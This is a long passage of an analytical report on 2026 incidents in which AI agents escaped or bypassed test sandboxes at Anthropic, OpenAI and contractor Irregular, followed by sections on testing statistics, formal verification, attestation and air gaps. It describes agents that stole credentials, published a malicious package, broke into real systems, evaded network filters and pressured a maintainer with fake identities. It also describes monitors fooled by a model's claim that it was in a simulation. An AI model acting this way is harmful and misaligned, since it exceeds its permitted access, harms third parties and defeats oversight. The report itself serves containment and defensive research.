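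All six runs used a test environment from the contractor Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. Neither company had noticed. The earliest run took place in April, about three months before the search.

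In one incident, a model extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. The site's security checks removed the package, but nobody traced it to Anthropic. Anthropic informed Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

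A model broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which isolation failed, because isolation also fails when the machine is online and the model does nothing with the connection.

The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic later disclosed that these included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

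Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is reassuring, though four known cases are too few to show how many the search might miss. If it had a two-in-three chance of catching any given incident, the chance of catching all four would be:

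(2/3)^4 = 16/81, or about 20%

A search that misses one incident in three could therefore have produced the same result. Using Claude as the reviewer adds uncertainty. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the malicious package incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

The same reasoning had influenced Anthropic's first account. In July the company wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. After further experiments, it decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards concluding that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. But it still holds that the incidents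 would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave its reviewers in August. The report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November is a separate piece of work about AI's contribution to research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

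In its post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. While external tests of unreleased models were paused, it built a program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The program can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

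Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow new rules. By default the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet. The old wording told it that there was no internet, which nobody had checked.

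### One contractor, several developers

Irregular also ran tests for other developers. On 4 August OpenAI reported a separate incident in one of these tests. The company said that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" but that a misconfiguration had left them online (quoted in Willison 2026). The model was supposed to attack an invented company, but that company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the website. Meta disclosed an incident at about the same time, and a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had described, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Google confirmed an incident in an Irregular test about four months after the test took place.

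Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. According to CTech, Irregular traced the incidents to one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had invented the target company's name and did not realise that it matched a real internet domain. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation.

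The matching name explains why a model attacked a particular victim, but the model could reach that victim only because the connection was open. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and only one of them depended on a shared name. In another, the model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company.

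Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's account was not really a technical report and contained "a lot of marketing spin". He objected to its argument that incidents with one underlying cause were not materially separate, pointing out that the same post described internet access as a problem behind many incidents at several organisations. Counting by cause and counting by incident are both useful to an inspector, because one repair may fix several tests that share a cause, but each victim still needs to know what happened to its own systems.

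Irregular blamed the incidents on human oversight and argued that models need internet access for testers to measure their full abilities, according to Johnson (2026), *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. That is a reasonable argument for connecting some tests on purpose, but it doesn't account for these tests, which Irregular's customers had understood to be offline. Irregular has promised a paper on standards for internet access.

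Because the developers shared a contractor, one company's mistake affected several of them. Sharing a contractor also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI and Meta both reported similar incidents within about a week of Anthropic's disclosure. No developer could have seen the pattern from its own records alone.

### OpenAI's network filter in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead connected the pause with incidents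 over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

This failure came two months after OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment. It came to light much faster than the May and July failures, and the reports mention no victim like Hugging Face. But OpenAI was relying on the filter at the time, and an agent got around it while doing its ordinary work. The escapes from virtual machines that OpenAI reported in October suggest that the filter was not the only weak point.

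OpenAI has continued to report attempts to get around isolation. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal research model that tried to reach the internet by other means after the sandbox's approved network route stopped working.

On 9 October, Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. This includes tests that need the internet, such as those of web search, so Anthropic is going without some of its testing while it checks.

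### How long the faults lasted

The table covers the main cases from the summer and autumn. It leaves out tests in which the developer had deliberately switched on internet access.

| Case | What the developer had claimed | What was wrong | How it came to light | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Agents could fetch software packages but not reach the internet | A previously unknown flaw in the permitted package service | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days; OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after they got online | METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour; CrowdStrike on key findings |
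| Anthropic, four incidents from January onwards | The models had no internet access | Irregular's environment was connected by mistake | Anthropic searched old records, up to seven months later | METR, by agreement |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google, other tests by Irregular | The test was isolated | The same mistake, in the OpenAI and Meta cases | OpenAI and Meta disclosed theirs in early August; Google confirmed its case about four months after the test | Irregular investigated its own environment |
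| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A filter controlled the agent's network access | An agent got past the filter | OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause by 25 September | No outside reviewer named |

EDRM (2026), a trade body for legal and data professionals, warned against treating the summer's cases as one repeated failure. It distinguished the previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service from the misconfigurations that affected Anthropic and Meta, and described a case at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in which the list of permitted destinations was too broad. A tester who tried a forbidden connection beforehand could have found the open connections at Irregular, but that test would not have found the OpenAI flaw.

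The simpler faults nevertheless lasted longer. For months, Anthropic's records contained evidence of an open connection, including passages in which models discussed whether the systems they had reached were real. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching the network would have had time to step in. At OpenAI, the fault was harder to find, but the agents' activity was so heavy that it crashed a service and set off alarms.

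### Tests that could not be solved

Many of the agents began looking for a way out when their assigned task was blocked. In OpenAI's environment, the first known attempt to get online came on 8 May, from an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not open. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target.

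OpenAI measured the effect in ExploitGym, the test that led its agents to Hugging Face. It measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or about 22%, and the test's creators had suspected that some were impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another came from those 198. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives:

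(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is partly expected, because agents have less reason to ask for help with a task they can do. But OpenAI also found that agents probed their sandboxes more the longer it let them work. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent may probe its containment harder when a test goes wrong, so a broken test can lead to more probing than the engineers who built the sandbox planned for. Anthropic's new rules therefore require testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

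## What a passed test shows about a laboratory barrier and about software isolation

A passed containment test usually shows more about a BSL-4 laboratory than about an isolated AI system. A virus doesn't look for gaps, so a tester can put a harmless substitute through the laboratory's barrier and learn how the virus would fare. A capable AI system can search for gaps, and a stronger one may find what a weaker one missed. A laboratory's test result also tends to stay valid longer, because walls and filters wear out slowly, while an engineer can change a sandbox's settings several times a day. Finally, inspectors can count the pipes, cables and doors that pass through a laboratory wall, but nobody can list every way through the software around an AI agent.

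This argument is broadly right, but laboratories also depend on people and software, and some sandbox faults are as easy to find as a draught.

### Substitutes for the hazard

Technicians test exhaust filters with oil droplets rather than Ebola virus, and they test heat treatment with bacterial spores that are harder to kill than the virus. The rating of a HEPA filter is also conservative because it refers to particles of 0.3 micrometres, about the size that filters catch least well. Larger particles tend to run into the fibres, and collisions with air molecules knock much smaller ones into them.

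Viral mutation doesn't undermine the tests. A virus multiplies only in living cells, and a particle stuck in a filter leaves no descendants, so viruses have no way to get better at passing through filters.

Sandbox tests usually use a list of forbidden connections to try, a human tester or an earlier model in place of the AI system. Any of these may be less capable than the system that will later work in the sandbox. A passed test may therefore not show that the sandbox can contain that system, just as killing a heat-sensitive microbe doesn't show that an autoclave can kill hardier ones.

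Models also differ in how readily they attack things they shouldn't. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed. Anthropic later replayed the run from one point in its record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Even a model that attacks 13% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing five replays without an attack, so a short trial with one of the other models could easily have suggested that the situation was safe.

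One remedy is to have the AI system itself try to escape first, as Anthropic now asks. The tester is then as capable as the system being contained, but the test still has to resemble the system's later work. Anthropic found that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution inside the permitted area. A one-hour supervised attempt would also be a poor guide to runs like those in the Anthropic incidents, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

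A single good result can also be luck. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When staff later re-ran that model from points in the same record, it kept attacking in most re-runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has caused no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after zero complications in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, if n is more than 30.

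The same rule works for test runs. If each run has a chance p of failing, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 run in 333 would fail.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed ended in a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate:

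chance that 1,000 runs show nothing = (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 96%

A trial of 1,000 runs would almost always have found no break-ins. Anthropic would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The test runs also have to outnumber the runs that follow them. To be 95% confident that the expected number of break-ins in the next 141,006 runs is below one, a developer first needs about 423,000 runs without a break-in.

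One spore test provides far more trials than one run of an AI agent. A strip carries about a million spores, so if none grows after a single cycle, the rule of three puts the survival rate below about 3 in a million. An agent run can take more than a day and counts as one trial.

The rule assumes the trials are independent, but Anthropic's weren't. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, with the model attacking the same organisation each time. All seven runs now known took place in environments from one contractor. Suppose a developer's 1,000 clean runs consist of 40 exercises run 25 times each, and each exercise either has an open connection or doesn't. Repeating an exercise then adds little information, so n is closer to 40 than to 1,000, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 7.5%. Spore tests have the same weakness. A million spores on one strip sit in one spot, so together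 they amount to a single trial of whether the heat reached every part of the tank.

Failures can also spread from one run to the next. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, so if one agent found a way out, the others could soon use it. An agent's chance of getting out might rise from one in many thousands before the discovery to near certainty afterwards, and a calculation with a constant p cannot describe that change.

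The runs also have to be of the same kind. The figure of 1 in 23,500 is an average over many exercises, and the rate probably differed greatly between agents that could do their task and agents that couldn't. In one situation, Mythos 5's rate was 83%.

A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Anthropic's count of break-ins was zero for months because nobody had searched for them.

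### Why laboratory results carry over to untested cases

Testers can try only some of the conditions a barrier will meet, so they need a reason to expect similar results in the others. In a laboratory, physics gives them one, since a room that leaks 0.4 litres a second at 500 pascals won't leak 100 litres a second at 490. But software can respond very differently to similar inputs. A proxy may block a million forbidden sites and then admit the next one because its name contains a permitted name.

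The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worked through an example in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied numbers 27 binary digits long, which gives 2^54 possible multiplications. The machine could do 2^14 of them a second:

2^54 / 2^14 = 2^40 seconds, or more than 30,000 years

From this he concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a piece of hardware, so he was not contrasting machines with programs. How much a passed test shows depends on whether the behaviour changes gradually with conditions, as a leak does, or can be right for one input and wrong for the next. The program that controls a BSL-4 laboratory's fans can pass a test and still fail on another input, just as a sandbox can.

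Dijkstra was writing about a "black box", a mechanism that the tester can only give inputs to and observe. Someone who studies how a mechanism works inside may be able to show that if a few cases come out right, the others must too.

A tester can also try every case if there are few enough, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out. A door interlock has only a few combinations. A network rule has more, but still a finite number. The older internet addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, which a tester could try in 72 minutes at a million attempts a second. But each address has 65,536 numbered entrances, called ports, and trying every port at every address would take about nine years. Even then, the tester would not know what a permitted service does with a cleverly written request.

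The standard treatment of the limits of testing comes from aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run it for about 10 billion hours, on average, to see one failure. That is more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

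Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one cited experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Nobody has set a target failure rate for AI isolation, but testers could show that a sandbox meets a lenient one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", which still leaves room for useful claims. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. About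 3,000 clean, independent runs of a sandbox would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs of that kind, but no realistic amount of testing would support a claim of one in a billion.

### Whether layers multiply

Developers can reply that a sandbox has several layers and that all of them would have to fail. Two HEPA filters in series work on this principle. A particle that gets through the first filter is not much more likely than other particles to get through the second, so engineers can multiply the small fractions that each filter lets through.

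Aviation engineers hoped software would work the same way. They proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote between the results, so that one team's mistake would be outvoted. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because people tend to make the same mistakes at the same difficult points.

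Butler and Finelli add that a long test without joint failures can't show that software versions fail independently either. In their example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together about once in 10 million hours, so a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures several hundredfold.

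The assumption that layers fail independently is even harder to defend when an AI agent is trying to get out. The inputs in these experiments were not chosen to cause failures, but an agent can choose its inputs for that purpose. The skills that get it out of a virtual machine will probably also help it get past the firewall. Extra layers still help because each gives staff another chance to notice the attempt, but an operator can't simply multiply the layers' failure rates.

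### How long a result lasts

Laboratory filters tear and gaskets harden, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out. A passed test should therefore stay valid longer for an unchanged sandbox than for a laboratory.

Few sandboxes stay unchanged, though. Suppose that engineers make ten changes a day to the settings, and that each has one chance in 1,000 of opening a route to the internet. The chance that a route opens within a day is about 1%. Over a year of 3,650 changes:

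1 − 0.999^3,650 ≈ 97%

A yearly test would be nearly useless here, while a test every morning would keep the risk on any given day to about 1%. A passed test becomes less reliable with each change to the system, not with the passage of time. The Federal Select Agent Program can rely on yearly tests and retests after major changes because laboratories rarely replace a fan. A developer that changes its settings daily needs automatic tests to get the same assurance.

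A new AI model may be able to exploit a sandbox flaw that earlier models could not, whereas Ebola virus will be no better at getting through a filter next year than it is this year. A sandbox therefore needs a new test when the model changes, even if its settings have not.

### Counting the ways through

A laboratory's drawings show each pipe and cable that passes through the wall, and a technician can check them for leaks one at a time with smoke. The pressure decay test works without the drawings because it measures the total leakage through all the holes in the room, including any that nobody knows about.

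No single measurement does this for a sandbox. Dijkstra noted that if a program has N parts and each is right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is p^N. With 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, that chance is about 37%. Most faults don't provide a way out of the sandbox, but an AI system that searches for one needs to find only one fault that does.

The nearest equivalent to a whole-room test is to record the traffic on every cable, since cables, like pipes, can all be counted. The recording would include traffic that left through an unknown flaw. But an escape through a permitted service can look like ordinary use, so someone still has to identify it in the recording.

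An operator can count a laboratory's openings only if they have drawn its boundary in the right place. At Pirbright, the boundary extended to buried pipes that two organisations shared. Dugway posted live spores in samples that staff believed were dead. Even a perfect leak test of every room would have missed both escape routes.

### Wrong settings and unknown flaws

Some of the 2026 failures came from wrong settings, so the sandbox was not what its designers had intended. Others came from unknown flaws in the software the design relied on, even though the sandbox matched its design. A passed test is strong evidence against a wrong setting but weak evidence against an unknown flaw.

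A tester can look for an open connection by trying to contact an outside server from the machine where the agent's commands will run. If the server receives the message, the sandbox is open. This takes seconds and is much like holding a smoke pencil to a door. Anthropic accepted that carefully checking every route to the internet before its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. If a machine had an open connection, the first attempt would almost certainly have got through, whereas 1,000 runs of an agent would probably have shown nothing.

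The check has to start from the place where the agent will work, and it should cover more than ordinary web traffic, because a network that blocks web pages may still allow the lookups that turn website names into addresses. A connection can fail because the network is closed or because the tester's tool is broken, so the tester should first try the tool on a machine that is definitely online, as a control. Laboratories likewise incubate an untreated spore strip beside the treated one to show that live spores would have grown.

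The OpenAI containers behind the Hugging Face attack could have passed this check, because the escape was through a flaw in the package service. Inspectors have to search for such a flaw, and if they find nothing, they may not have searched long enough. Within a week of OpenAI blocking the routes it knew about, an agent got through a different flaw.

In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, drew Dijkstra's lesson from the Anthropic incidents, that testing can uncover vulnerabilities but can't prove that none exist. He argued that companies should therefore design systems that prevent harm whatever an agent believes about its surroundings. His advice is sound for unknown flaws, but the Anthropic incidents are a poor example of it.

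### What leak tests leave out in a laboratory

The yearly tests of a BSL-4 laboratory do not measure how likely a tired worker is to prick a finger with a needle, although human activities caused all the recorded infections at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick.

Sabotage and theft are harder still to test for. A worker who wants to take a pathogen out can search for gaps just as an AI agent can, and may already have permission to open the freezer. The room could pass all its tests on the day someone steals a vial. Laboratories rely instead on background checks, inventories and watchful colleagues, but they can't stage 1,000 thefts to measure how often these safeguards fail.

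BSL-4 laboratories do contain people who could search for a way past the barrier, but there are few of them, the authorities have vetted them, and they have to go home and sleep and could go to prison. In a test of an AI system's hacking skills, the developer deliberately puts the system inside the barrier and can run a great many copies of it at once.

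## Technical ways to make software isolation checkable from outside

Testing can't fully assure an outsider that software is isolated, because an unknown flaw can survive any number of tests and engineers can change the settings afterward. A mathematical proof can rule out some flaws, and some computers can report which software they have loaded. A developer can also unplug the network cables or let inspectors install their own monitoring equipment.

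### Proofs about a kernel

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel kept small by leaving out everything that can run as an ordinary program, such as file systems, network software and device drivers.

The first proof took 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Klein (2009) put the effort at about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and research that later projects could reuse. Before the final stage of the proof began in earnest, several student projects and early work on adapting the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof then uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings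 of the specification, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The proof shows that the code does what the specification describes and nothing more. A specification can itself be bad, so the team also proved that the specification has three security properties. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, these mean that a program cannot, without permission, change another program's data, learn that data or interfere with the other program's use of the computer's resources. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) puts the work on information flow, which covers the second property, at about 51 person-months.

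An outsider can check all this without relying on the developers, because the code and proofs are public and anyone can run the proof checker. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it forbids the right things, but according to Klein, it is a third as long as the code.

The seL4 Foundation reports that since the team finished the kernel's correctness proof in 2009, nobody has found a defect in the verified code that breaks the proof. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. A 2026 release fixed more of them, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several. One would expect this pattern if the proofs work, though the claim about the verified code comes from the people who maintain the kernel.

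The seL4 Foundation also publishes what the proofs leave unchecked. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for one type of processor, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware, which is assumed to work as its makers describe. The proofs don't cover timing channels either, in which one program learns something from how long another's work takes. Such a channel would matter little to an AI agent trying to reach a stranger's website, but agents in separate sandboxes on one machine might use it to signal to one another.

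The proofs also have a more practical gap. Network cards and many other devices write directly to memory, and the proofs assume that they don't misuse this ability. A hardware unit can restrict them, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no verified version of the kernel accounts for that unit. According to Heiser, the proofs also apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core, while servers have dozens.

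Size explains why nobody has simply verified Linux in the same way. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, and that a mainstream kernel is about 1,000 times as large as a microkernel like seL4. If its specification were also 1,000 times as long:

effort = 11 person-years × 1,000² = 11 million person-years

Splitting the kernel into 1,000 independent modules would in theory reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls that kind of saving highly optimistic. Code changes also require repairs to the proof. After Klein's team changed less than 5% of the seL4 code, the repair took about one person-year, although small local changes took days. A developer that changes its sandbox several times a day could therefore rely on a verified kernel only if it made those changes outside the kernel.

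Engineers can keep using Linux by running it in a virtual machine on top of seL4. An AI agent that exploited a flaw in Linux would then control only that virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own monitor program, so compromising one monitor does not give access to the other virtual machines. The engineers write down which components may communicate, and on some versions of seL4 a verified program sets up the machine to match that description. For one machine, at least, an inspector could read the permitted connections in a single file.

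Even with the proof, the kernel would have allowed any connection in that file. In 2026, agents reached the internet through a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let its containers use, so a verified kernel under those containers would have let the same traffic through.

Carmakers and armed forces already use seL4. Heiser mentions electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO and a 2021 event at which the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to try to take over a drone that seL4 protected. None succeeded. AI developers would need seL4 on servers, but one of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) calls its use in large server environments "underexplored". Another reports that a draft European standard for operating systems now includes formal verification among its accepted security measures, which could give manufacturers a reason to pay for verification.

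### Proofs about a harness

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal verification to a harness rather than to the model. It proves that the harness never produces an effect its policy forbids, even if the model can choose any action the harness accepts, at any time and for any reason.

Moon and Varshney write a simplified description of the harness and prove that it obeys the policy whatever sequence of actions it receives. They then prove that every step the detailed version can take corresponds to a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a matching effect. The two versions start in matching states and each step keeps them matching, so every possible history of the detailed version has a counterpart in the simplified one. The detailed version therefore obeys the policy too.

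A proof of isolation avoids the weakness of testing with a less capable model. A more capable AI system can choose a different sequence of actions, but the proof already covers every sequence. It therefore holds whether the model is trying to escape, has misunderstood its task or believes it is in a simulation.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface that offers four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside its assigned folder and use only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take. Claude models wrote the formal specification and the proofs, and the proof checker took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the program. A check that fast could run after every change to the harness, whereas repairing a kernel proof can take a year.

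The guarantee depends on every effect the agent can have on the outside world passing through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the interface lets the agent read files in only one folder, but a flaw in the underlying Python software also lets it run its own code, the agent can read any file the operating system allows. The theorem is then still true, but it no longer describes what the agent can do.

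A wide interface weakens the guarantee even when nothing is broken. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the harness can check that the model used a permitted action, but the command may do almost anything. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee is then only as good as the limits on the commands. Cybersecurity tests usually need such an action, because an agent can't show whether it can break into a computer by choosing from a few safe options. So the method suits an office assistant with a fixed set of tools much better than it suits the tests that went wrong in 2026.

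A proof can also be valid without showing that the program is safe. Moon and Varshney had an AI write the specification either with or without seeing the harness's code while it decided what to prove. In one of the two programs they tried, the AI that could see the code left a field blank because the template did not fit the program. The safety rule covered every entry in that field, so with no entries it was automatically true. The checker accepted the proof, and it passed all three of their extra quality checks. Similarly, an inspector could find no forbidden visitors in a logbook because nobody had filled it in.

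Moon and Varshney published the work at a workshop and believe it is the first such proof for an agent framework. It covers one small framework, and they recommend running a sandbox underneath it to catch anything that bypasses the interface. An outsider given their files could read the policy and recheck the proof, but would have to establish effect exclusivity some other way.

### Remote attestation

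A proof applies to a particular program, and an outsider also needs to know that the operator's machine is running that program. Remote attestation provides evidence of this in a report signed by the machine's hardware.

When the machine starts, code built into the hardware calculates a hash of the first program before running it. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. The first program then hashes the second before starting it, and so on up to the operating system and any settings that the designers have included. The hardware combines the results in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

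new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

A malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it, because each new value in the record is computed from the previous one.

To check the machine, the outsider sends it a random number. The hardware signs that number together with the value in the register, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The outsider checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, then compares the register value with the one the approved software would produce. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signed response.

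Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple records the hash of each software release in a public log designed so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The phone sends a request only after checking that the server's attested software appears in the log. Apple also publishes copies of the software for researchers to examine. The software leaves out the tools that would let Apple's staff log in to a running server, because the attestation report would be much less useful as evidence if an engineer could change the machine after it started.

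Private Cloud Compute protects users' data from people with access to the servers rather than containing a hostile AI agent, but the same arrangement would help with sandboxes. An inspector could test a sandbox on Monday, note its hash, and request a fresh report on Thursday. A matching hash would show that the machine had started with the same software and measured settings. The arrangement would also address the worry that a developer had exported settings from a machine other than the one that ran the test.

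The firewall may be on another device, though, and the permitted services on still others. Each device needs its own report, or the outsider has a signed account of only part of the boundary. Attestation doesn't detect unknown flaws either. The package service at OpenAI could have passed an attestation check every day in May 2026, because the flaw was part of the software that OpenAI meant to run. A report made at start-up also may not show that an agent has since taken control of the program.

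The outsider has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the key is still secret. The organisation under inspection often has the machine in its own building, and researchers with physical access have defeated some attestation hardware.

Similar hardware now exists for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how NVIDIA's "Confidential Computing" could let two parties test a model using only code that both have approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. They expect basic versions to be available soon but doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Ordinary attestation would already be much better than the developer's word for detecting mistakes and careless changes, but guarding against a developer determined to cheat would also require physically inspecting the machine.

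### Air gaps, one-way links and engineers on site

An inspector can check physical separation by looking at it. At an air-gapped test site, no machine should have working wireless hardware, and every cable from the machines should end at equipment inside the boundary. The inspector can trace the cables by hand.

This is the main advantage of the on-site testing that Jessica Ji recommended to Gold. An unplugged cable also protects against flaws that nobody knows about. If the package service had been inside an air gap, OpenAI's agents could still have taken it over and used it to pass messages, but the service would have had no route to Hugging Face. Irregular's open connection could not have gone unnoticed for months, because someone would have had to plug it in.

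The boundary has to enclose more than the sandbox, because a model running on servers elsewhere needs a connection to the sandbox. The developer can either put those servers inside the boundary, which means setting aside expensive AI chips for the test, or treat the connection as an opening and control what passes through it. Staff also have to copy in software libraries and test files beforehand, and if an agent needs another library, the test stops until somebody brings it.

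A one-way link makes some of this easier. In one common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so data cannot travel back whatever the software does. Such a link can deliver software to the test site without giving an agent a way out. A link in the other direction can send logs to a machine where the agent cannot alter them, though that machine must not run anything the logs contain.

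Ordinary network software expects the receiver to confirm that each packet of data has arrived, which is impossible on a one-way link, so engineers have to use special software and send everything more than once. If the link loses one packet in 1,000 and the losses are independent, sending each packet three times reduces the loss rate to one in a billion, but takes three times as long.

Air gaps have failed when people carried something across them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably got in on a removable drive. Dugway's live anthrax similarly got out because staff sent it out themselves. Researchers have also passed data out of air-gapped computers using sound, heat and radio signals, though these methods are generally slow and need a receiver nearby. An inspector would therefore want to see the rules for carrying equipment in and out,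 and records showing that staff followed them.

Militaries and some industrial plants have used air gaps for decades, so the method needs no new research, but it is inconvenient. Developers run tests in the cloud because an engineer anywhere can start hundreds of machines in minutes, but a customer in a shared data centre usually can't unplug a machine. An air gap also rules out testing whether a model can search the web. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that developers have a strong incentive to avoid security controls unless their competitors adopt them too. Air gaps slow testing, so one developer might hesitate to adopt them alone.

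Ji's other suggestion, a manual switch for cutting a model's network access, costs much less. She had in mind tests such as whether an agent can hack a bank. An inspector can use the switch to confirm that staff can stop a test, but not that nothing has already got out. Someone also has to know when to use it, which nobody did in the Anthropic incidents.

### Inspectors' equipment in a data centre

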